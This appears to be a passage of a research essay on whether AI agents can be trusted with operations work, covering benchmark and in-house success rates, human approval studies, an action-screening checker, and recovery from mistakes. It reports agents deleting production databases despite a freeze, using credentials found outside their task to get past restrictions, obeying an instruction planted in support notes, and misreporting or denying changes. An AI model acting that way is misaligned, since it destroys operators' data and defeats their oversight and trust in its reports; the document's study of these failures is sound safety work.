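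The result suggests that some apparent failures of reasoning come from not knowing how experienced engineers investigate a fault. A company with good runbooks should therefore give them to the agent, even if it doesn't turn them into scripts. But an agent with procedures still located the wrong fault more than a third of the time, which is far too often for it to make risky repairs alone. If a runbook covers an incident completely, a script can follow it without those errors. An agent with runbooks is most useful when the order of investigation is known but the findings need interpretation.

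Yang and colleagues found a smaller effect when they gave AOI corrected lists of diagnostic commands for 37 tasks that a stronger model had failed. The share of successful runs rose from 24.9 to 29.7 per cent, while the share of tasks solved at least once fell from 54 to 49 per cent. The agent seems to have become a little more consistent but a little less inventive, and many operations teams would accept that trade. However, the gain is about nine more successes in 185 runs, so it could be chance. The agent got no better at locating the faulty component. Yang and colleagues think this is because the answer depends on the state of the system at the time, which a list written beforehand can't account for. A procedure that also explained how to interpret the commands' results might help more.

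### Success rates in use at OpenAI

Companies that use agents every day can measure success on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates for the period between 1 August and 18 October. Agents succeeded without human intervention in an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and in an estimated 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models and serves them to users.

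An average over both kinds of work would misrepresent each of them. Monitoring is close to the operational tasks considered here, and even with a 79 per cent success rate, roughly one job in five failed or needed a person. Whether that is good enough depends on how the agent fails. The researchers lose a little time if it asks for help when it is unsure, but they could lose days of computing if it reports that a failing run is healthy. The published estimate doesn't separate these two kinds of failure.

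Agents succeeded less often on longer tasks, but success fell more slowly than it would if errors were independent. In October, agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If a six-hour task were two independent three-hour tasks, agents would complete about 21 per cent of the longer tasks ($0.46^2$). The estimates for March, 23 and 13 per cent, show the same pattern. Perhaps an agent that understands a task well enough to get halfway is likely to finish it. Researchers may also hand over long tasks only when they expect them to go well, and according to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected the figures.

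OpenAI also uses agents to investigate slowdowns in ChatGPT. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns*, reports that the agents have investigated 1,700 cases and found 600 root causes. The implied 35 per cent is not an accuracy rate, because some alerts may have had no lasting cause to find. In its account of the system, OpenAI calls fixing the regression "the hard part". Agents also propose repairs and check afterwards whether performance has recovered, but engineers approve every change.

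### A test for one named task

The payment company cannot tell from these figures whether its agent can be trusted to roll back a release. It needs a test of this one task, and it first has to decide what counts as a failure. Waking the engineer unnecessarily wastes some time, but rolling back a release that did not cause the problem, or one that has changed the data format, is the wrong action that $p$ is meant to measure. The test therefore has to include many incidents in which a rollback would be wrong, such as a sale that raises memory use or a harmless release that went out just before a network fault. If a rollback were right in every test case, an agent that always rolled back would get a perfect score.

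The cost of a mistake sets the failure rate the company can accept. Rearranging the earlier rule, the agent should act only if

$$p < h + \frac{D}{L}.$$

In the same invented example, an engineer acts wrongly 1 per cent of the time, a wait costs $20,000 and a mistake costs $1 million, so the agent's rate of wrong actions, $p$, must be below 3 per cent. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 99 independent cases with no wrong action, or 157 with one wrong action. The company should fix the number of cases before testing, because a team that keeps adding cases until the agent passes will eventually pass a bad agent.

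The cases also have to be different from one another. If the company runs each case $m$ times, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of runs on the same case, then $n$ runs contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. AOI's two scores on AIOpsLab fit a correlation of roughly 0.45, if the tasks' success rates follow a standard bell-free spread known as a beta distribution. At that value, 20 cases run eight times each are worth about 39 independent runs, not 160. It would be better to run 100 or more different cases once, and then repeat a selection of them eight times to find those on which the agent changes its mind.

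Test cases that engineers invent will still miss some of what happens in production. In their survey of operations agents, Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by where it comes from. For systems that have been tested, benchmark results rank lowest. Replays of past incidents are more realistic, but whoever prepares them already knows how the incident ended. Use by engineers shows that people find a system worth using, but not that services recover any better. Only a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm can establish that.

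For the payment company, such a comparison could begin with the agent investigating live incidents and recording what it would have done, while engineers make the repairs. If the agent does well, the company could randomly assign suitable incidents to the agent or the engineer on call, limiting the agent to a few servers at first. It would compare how long customers waited, how many wrong changes each made, and whether the fault came back within a few hours. A few dozen incidents could show a large difference in speed, but the company would still need the larger set of test cases to show that the agent's wrong actions are rare.

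The company has to repeat the test cases whenever the model, the agent's tools or the payment service changes substantially, even if the change is supposed to be an improvement. When Yang and colleagues trained the part of AOI that plans investigations, AOI's overall success rate on 63 new tasks rose from 33.7 to 42.9 per cent, mostly because it became much better at detecting faults. Its success rate at locating faults fell from 22.7 to 18.2 per cent. That fall is small enough to be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that the training would help a company that uses AOI to locate faults.

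## Whether people who approve each action catch mistakes

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes propose the wrong change. If the payment company adds an approval step, the harm depends on how many of those proposals the engineer refuses. Let $p$ again be the chance that the agent is wrong, and let $s$ be the share of its wrong proposals that the engineer stops. A wrong action then goes ahead with probability

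$$h = p(1-s).$$

In the earlier example, $p$ was 3 per cent and $h$ was 1 per cent, which assumes that the engineer stops two in three wrong proposals. A large experiment in 2026 found that people stopped a far smaller share.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of 1,053 paid professional testers. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had until then normally asked for permission before running a command. A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study and had them work in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

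The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic ran the same commands through the "auto mode" checker, a model that reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, but those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it only about 5 per cent of the time. The checker's block rate did not change with session length.

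The checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the people and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the checker alone.

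That is less than their own catch rate would suggest. If the testers and the checker had made mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the checker allowed. Presumably the harmful commands that the checker allowed tended to look harmless to the testers too. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a more hopeful result. In an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups that combined people and AI systems did better than either alone, because their errors differed and cancelled out. But those people made their own diagnoses, whereas someone at a permission prompt only reacts to a proposal.

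The catch rate matters a great deal to the earlier calculation. Since $p-h = ps$, the threshold for the cost of a mistake, with $D$ still the cost of waiting, becomes

$$L^{*} = \frac{D}{ps}.$$

With the same invented figures, a 3 per cent error rate and a wait that costs $20,000, the thresholds are:

| Share of the agent's wrong proposals that the person stops | Approval is worth the wait if a mistake costs more than |
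|---|---|
| Two in three | $1 million |
| 13.6 per cent | $4.9 million |
| 5 per cent | $13 million |
| 6 in 1,053, in addition to what a checker blocks | $117 million |

These thresholds assume that an engineer woken to judge a single rollback would catch mistakes at the same rate as testers clicking through routine prompts. The engineer may well do better.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic was testing its own product, which it planned to make the default, and it doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. The commands were the kind the checker is meant to block, so the checker might do worse on a wrong repair that looks like ordinary maintenance, such as rolling back a release that had nothing to do with the fault.

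The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in somebody else's test environment and could reasonably assume that nothing important would break. An engineer who will have to restore the payment database has more reason to read the prompt. The engineer also knows which servers matter. The testers lacked that knowledge, which is one of the main reasons for involving a person.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so 13.6 per cent could mean that everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one person in seven catches nearly all of them. In the second case, a company could find the good reviewers and give them the work. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17 to 5 per cent, because the two figures come from different groups of people, and those who click through prompts without reading may reach their fiftieth sooner.

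Anthropic doesn't report how often either side of this experiment raised false alarms, although a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the checker used at the time wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It also let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Users who read the approval prompt have an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant.

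Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

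Even after these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The earlier post also says that the checker can't replace "careful human review" of such changes, which include a payment rollback. But the experiment gives little reason to think that a permission prompt produces careful review. A company that follows the advice has to give its engineers fewer decisions, more time for each, and evidence they can check.

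### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

The 3 per cent rejection rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.1 per cent of commands. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans also doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another design, or because reading it made them realise they had asked for the wrong thing. A permission prompt gives users less opportunity to reconsider the design or the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

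Some of the gap probably reflects better review. A plan usually arrives before the agent has done much, when changing direction is easy, and people have far fewer plans than commands to review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the designs of approval systems and finds that plans and displays of proposed file edits give reviewers the richest information. Most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line.

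The command shown in an approval prompt often doesn't reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

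According to Anthropic, as of June 2026 about half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that lets it run some commands without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A company that relies on its engineers to approve each action should therefore check whether they can turn off the prompts, and whether they have.

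Reviewing a plan can't catch an agent that departs from a good one. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, actions and screenshots (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used it for tasks such as ordering a pizza. In one run, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. On a harder task, comparing the price of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets, participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts.

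The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people tested it and found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. In the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The samples are tiny, but the problem is easy to recognise in operations, where finding the faulty release, rolling it back and checking response times is a good plan even when the agent has picked the wrong release.

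### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, describes how people's habits differ with experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

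Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. This seems plausible, and it would be a sensible use of attention. But the users who reached 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may have supervised this way from the start.

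The reasons for interrupting also suggest that people were mostly steering the work. In about a third of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. The study doesn't report how many interruptions prevented harm.

Interrupting an agent can work well when it is spending twenty minutes on the wrong approach, but is much less useful when a single command can delete a table in under a second. At the payment company, someone watching could stop a gradual rollback after the first two servers, but only if the agent pauses there long enough for them to notice that the delay hasn't fallen.

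The agent can also stop to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Asking helps when the agent is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

### What research on automation predicts

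Psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits and control rooms long before coding agents existed. This bias can lead people to miss a fault because no alarm went off, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. Approving a dangerous command is the second kind of mistake. People are more likely to make it when the machine is usually right, because checking almost never finds an error.

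A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared higher and lower degrees of automation. People generally performed better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it failed and they had to take over. This trade-off looked sharpest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, though that comparison rests on very few experiments. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) also found, in a simulation of air traffic control, that people with less automation were faster to resolve conflicts the system had missed.

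An agent that asks for approval has already chosen the action. If this research applies, an engineer who works out a repair and then compares it with the agent's should be more likely to notice a mistake than one who sees only the agent's proposal. However, the findings about failure concern how well people took over when the machine failed, not how well they spotted one bad proposal among many good ones. Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces.

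Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

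In one of those experiments, for example, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

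An approver therefore helps only if they know something the agent doesn't or judge better than it does. The engineer who knows about an unrecorded data conversion should improve the decision, but one who has never seen the payment system's code probably won't, and may refuse a correct repair. The experiments are an imperfect comparison, because in most of them the person could choose any answer, while an approver can only allow or refuse an action.

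Reviewers may not notice that they are doing badly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the available checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed.

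Skill with Python helped people fix the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of them and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes) as on tasks where they didn't (5.8 minutes).

A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Participants also did better in the second half of the study (51 per cent, up from 28), after seeing their results from the first half. The feedback may have helped, but practice could also explain the gain.

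Dissanayake and colleagues studied people who were checking finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) separates that task from approving actions, because an action's effects may never appear in the code. An engineer asked to approve a database restart must judge something that hasn't happened yet, which is arguably harder than rereading a program at leisure.

### Every action, the plan, or only the exceptions

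Companies disagree about how much people should review. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues instead that people have to supervise while the agent works, because they can't reliably find its errors by looking at its results and no developer can test every sequence of actions beforehand. Both positions could be right, since people may need to intervene during the work but be unable to do it well two hundred times a day.

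An agent that asks for approval less often should leave people with more attention for each question. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, in which it tried to take 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of them, and the other seven went too far, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

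| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions stopped | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model, which referred some actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The second row matters most for operations. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. Cutting the number of prompts almost in half did not make people stricter. Blocking everything the model referred would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the user needed.

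Anthropic's experiment raises the same concern, because testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the checker blocked. If the checker had asked them instead of blocking, and they had answered the same way, 85 per cent of those commands would have gone ahead. People would surely pay more attention to a prompt that appeared once a week with a warning than to those in the experiment, but the experiment didn't test this. In auto mode, the agent normally looks for another way when an action is blocked, and people start approving actions individually only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

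The standing rules did worst because they left most decisions to the prompts. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They still felt as much in control as everyone else did.

Yan's participants had nothing of their own at stake, and some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was unrequested but harmless. Engineers can also write much narrower rules than "ask before deleting". The result is still a reason not to treat "ask a person" as the safe choice whenever a company can't decide what an agent may do.

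| What the person reviews | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | Covers steps that depart from the plan | Attention falls, and users turn the prompts off |
| The plan | Shows the purpose and order of the work | Misses a wrong target or a wrong result along the way |
| Exceptions only | Leaves time to examine risky actions | Relies on the screening, and people may still approve what it flags |

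For the payment company, reviewing every command looks like the weakest design. Most commands in an investigation only read data, and asking the engineer to approve them uses up attention needed for the rollback. Reviewing the plan makes more sense if it names the release, the servers and the evidence, which the engineer can easily check. Software would also have to block any command outside the plan, because nobody would be watching each step.

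Reviewing exceptions works only if the screening is good. Yan notes that a separate stress test found that automated permission systems missed some cases in which the user's request was ambiguous. Some actions should also be blocked outright, without asking anyone for approval. If nobody at the company would knowingly let the agent delete the customer database, a block protects it better than a prompt that someone might approve late at night. Legal oversight duties may still require a person to approve certain changes.

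### An experiment on live operations

None of these studies measures what companies most need to know, which is how often engineers stop a wrong change to a system they run themselves. A field experiment could measure it. Companies would randomly assign suitable incidents to one of four arrangements:

1. An engineer approves every change.
2. An engineer approves a plan, and software holds the agent to it.
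3. A checker screens each change and refers the risky ones to an engineer.
4. The checker blocks the risky changes and nobody reviews the rest.

The agent would propose actions as usual, and the researchers would occasionally replace a proposal with a wrong one. Software would stop the wrong action from running even if someone approved it. Some substitutes should be obviously dangerous, and others should be plausible mistakes, such as rolling back a harmless release, because those are harder to notice and probably more common. For the second arrangement, the substitutes need to include both faulty plans and commands that depart from a sound plan. The researchers would have to test the checker in the fourth arrangement with the same substitutes.

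Wrong proposals have to be rare, or engineers will be more alert than usual. Suppose the researchers replace one proposal in 200 with a wrong one. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 15 per cent from one of 30 per cent, they would need about 120 wrong proposals, and therefore about 24,000 proposals in total, for each arrangement. Results from the same engineer will resemble each other, so the actual number would be higher. Several large companies would probably have to take part for some months.

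The researchers should also record how often engineers refuse correct repairs, how long customers wait and how much real harm occurs. Engineers would have to agree to take part, and knowing that some proposals are tests may make them more careful. Their catch rate would then overestimate the rate at a company that runs no such tests. Telling engineers straight away when they have approved a substitute would also change their behaviour, so only a randomly chosen half should be told before the study ends. If that half went on to catch many more substitutes than the other half, companies could keep the tests as a permanent part of the approval step.

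Someone who sells neither the agent nor the checker should run the experiment, with the commands and the analysis fixed in advance. The most useful result would be the number of wrong proposals, for each kind of change, that the checker allowed but engineers stopped. In Anthropic's test, that number was 6 out of 116. It could be much higher on engineers' own systems, where they have information the checker lacks.

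## Whether mistakes can be undone

If neither the engineer nor the checker stops a wrong change, the harm depends on whether anyone can put it right. Some changes are reversible, meaning that software can return the system to exactly its earlier state. The payment company can restore a setting, for example, if it saved the old value. Other changes allow only compensation, a second action that makes up for the first without erasing it. If the company charges a customer twice, it can refund the second charge, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. A few changes are final, such as emailing one customer's records to another or deleting the last copy of a table.

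*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes the saga, a way of compensating for failed processes that dates from 1987, long before companies had AI agents. When a long process fails partway, software runs a compensating action for each completed step, in reverse order. Suppose an agent has opened an account for a new employee, used it to order a laptop and emailed the start date, and the person then turns down the job. The agent sends a correction, cancels the laptop order and closes the account. If it closed the account first, it might no longer be able to cancel the order. If the laptop has already shipped, somebody has to arrange a return.

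An action can also become harder to undo over time. IT Brew (2026) describes an agent that reads job-completion forms for a cleaning company and decides whether each form updates an existing record or starts a new one. If the agent overwrites a good record, the company may pay the wrong amount for the job. Combs, who helped deploy the agent, added a second agent that puts new records in a temporary store and alerts an employee, who can undo a mistake. Correcting the record is enough until payday, after which the company has to recover the money or pay the difference.

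A company can often cancel a payment or message only before it is sent. It can remove a wrong payment from tonight's batch, but after the bank sends the batch, the company can only ask the recipient to return the money. Delaying some irreversible actions therefore gives the company time to cancel them. For instance, it could hold every email an agent writes for ten minutes before sending it. The delay helps only if someone checks the emails for mistakes during that time.

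### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze, which meant the agent needed his permission to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that it nevertheless deleted a live database with entries on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that Replit was using the same database for previews, testing and the live application. When asked why, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" because the database looked empty. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible reason that isn't the real one.

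The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his post reproduced in the AI Incident Database. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that Replit could still restore.

The second deletion happened in February 2026 at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Alexey Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) that he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. He used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it has built in a "state file". He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

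While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old state file across. The agent started using it without his noticing, then proposed having Terraform destroy everything listed in the current state file, which it said would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead, but the file now described the live course platform. Terraform deleted the platform, its database with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic snapshots (copies of the database at particular moments). AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

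Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, and Grigorev blames himself. The agent had advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he wanted to save $5 to $10 a month. An approval step would probably not have saved the database, since the agent announced what it was about to do and Grigorev, who was watching, didn't object.

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. In April 2026 an agent was working on its staging system, a test copy of the live one, when a credential didn't match. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. Jer Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and that the deletion took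 nine seconds.

Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the agent used the programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway keeps its own disaster backups at another site, and it recovered the data. Crane confirmed the recovery, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour undo period to the programming interface, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

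| Case | What the agent was doing | What it deleted | What saved the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Building an application during a freeze | The live database | Replit's rollback |
| DataTalks.Club | Removing duplicate cloud resources | The live platform, its database and the automatic snapshots | A snapshot that only AWS support could see |
| PocketOS | Working on a test system | The live database and the backups on the same volume | Railway's own backups at another site |

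Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, observe that in all three cases the instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data was saved by something the agent couldn't reach. A backup gives little protection against an agent that has the credentials to delete it.

A company also can't rely on its provider to recover deleted data. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume by hand through the same interface. antjanlaban (2026) asked in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* whether Railway could recover it, and an employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway may well have had a disaster backup of this volume too, but nobody in the thread mentions one.

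The three cases can't show how often deleted data is recovered, because founders may be more willing to write about a disaster that ended well. All three involved ordinary work. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites a study by Al Hasan and Biswas that found 547 confirmed safety failures in 16,586 reported issues with coding agents. More than 65 per cent of the failures happened while the agent was fixing a bug or setting something up.

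### An experiment on nine databases

Kaya and colleagues investigated whether the damage after a mistake depends on the model, the restrictions on it, or the database engine (the software that stores the data and carries out commands). They built an invented online shop with live and test data, and marked every fiftieth live record as protected. A trial counted as a permanent loss if a protected record was still missing or wrongly altered after they tried to recover it.

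In the first part, which used no model, they wrote 22 mistakes, such as deleting a table, updating every row instead of a few, and running a test-data clean-up on the live data. A script then made each mistake on whichever of four database engines it applied to. Without preparation, 17 of 21 mistakes caused permanent loss on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on MySQL and on MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With the minimum backup described in each engine's documentation, none caused permanent loss.

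This confirms that the recipes work, but a real company would find recovery harder. The researchers took each backup just after loading the data, and no customer placed an order between the backup and the mistake. On MySQL and MariaDB, one scripted mistake created an account with full administrator rights, and restoring the data did not remove it.

In the second part, six small models whose weights anyone can download ran as agents in 9,468 trials on nine engines. Each agent had up to 15 turns to complete a task such as clearing out test data or freeing disk space. In one task, it had to summarise support notes, one of which contained a planted instruction to delete all cancelled orders. The table shows how often the four main models caused permanent loss, in about 432 trials per engine for each configuration. "Out of the box" means the engine's standard settings, usually with administrator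 rights for the agent.

| Engine | Any protected record lost, out of the box | Original records lost, out of the box | Original records lost, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
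| MySQL | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | 6.3% | No user accounts |

The agents also destroyed protected records on Cassandra, in 14.4 per cent of the out-of-the-box trials, but the researchers recovered everything because Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. On ClickHouse, recovery cut the loss from 15.7 to 3.9 per cent. The researchers tested recovery within seconds, however. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for only eight minutes by default, so an engineer who noticed the deletion the next morning would be too late to recover it this way.

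Loss varied about as much between models as between engines, from 3.0 to 16.8 per cent with default settings. The experiment therefore can't show whether a company would gain more by changing its engine or its model.

The first column also overstates the damage. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the agent had deleted only a backup copy of the orders table and left the originals intact. Most of these losses came from a task with instructions to remove everything not on a list, and the copy was not on the list. Many people would say the agent did as it was told. Kaya and colleagues count the copy because a company might rely on it, but the second column is a better measure of lost business records.

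Two other choices made the figures worse. On Valkey, the live data sat in the database that every connection starts in, so 23 of the 57 losses came from commands the agent meant for the test data. MySQL normally keeps a log of changes that can help rebuild lost data, but the researchers loaded the data with the log off and cleared the log before each trial.

### What least privilege prevented

The least-privilege accounts mostly prevented the agent from deleting or emptying whole tables, but on most engines they still let it delete and change individual records. The restrictions eliminated the loss of original records on Valkey and Kafka, where they blocked the commands that caused nearly all of it. They made almost no difference on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse. In 8 of 36 paired trials of the disk-space task on MySQL, the restrictions blocked the agent's attempt to empty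 or delete a table, and the agent deleted rows from it instead.

The planted instruction caused between a third and just over half of the losses of original records on those four engines under default settings, and nearly as many under least privilege. On SQL engines, agents that read the instruction obeyed it 35 to 48 per cent of the time. If deleting orders is part of an agent's job, a company can't forbid it, but it could limit how many orders the agent may delete at once or keep deleted orders in a separate table for a month.

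The scripted tests showed the same gap. Least privilege blocked every attempt to delete a table or change its structure, but only a quarter of the mass deletions and none of the mass updates. A filter for dangerous commands stopped half of the mass deletions and all of the mass updates. The researchers wrote the filter in the same week as the mistakes, so it would probably do worse elsewhere. Neither protection stopped a clean-up meant for test data that ran on the live data, because the account was allowed to run every command in it.

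Some agents also got around their restrictions, much as the PocketOS agent did. The researchers had left an administrator's password in a table of the live data. Agents with least-privilege accounts saw it in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24, nearly always after the engine had rejected a command. Most used it to finish their assigned task, such as adding a field to the orders, but two of the 24 trials ended in permanent loss.

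Recovery also requires knowing what to restore. In at least 149 of 739 trials with damage (20.2 per cent), the agent left no usable account of what it had changed. Most of these agents ran out of turns before reporting anything. In at least 26 of the 616 reports written after causing damage, agents missed or denied the change. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to compare the database with its earlier state instead of relying on the agent's report.

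### Why the rates don't carry over to leading models

Kaya and colleagues ran compressed versions of the models on one laptop and treated them as a source of realistic mistakes. They didn't test any leading model or commercial agent. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the models completed only 8 to 26 per cent of ordinary tasks out of the box. A leading model would avoid many of these models' mistakes, and would probably run out of turns less often before reporting.

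A leading model would not necessarily cause less loss in every setting. In the hazardous MySQL trials, the two models that handled the engine better lost protected records 28 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the other two. A more capable agent can complete more destructive commands and is better at finding a password. With only two pairs of models compared, the difference could easily reflect something other than capability. But the model that deleted PocketOS's database was Anthropic's flagship at the time, according to Crane.

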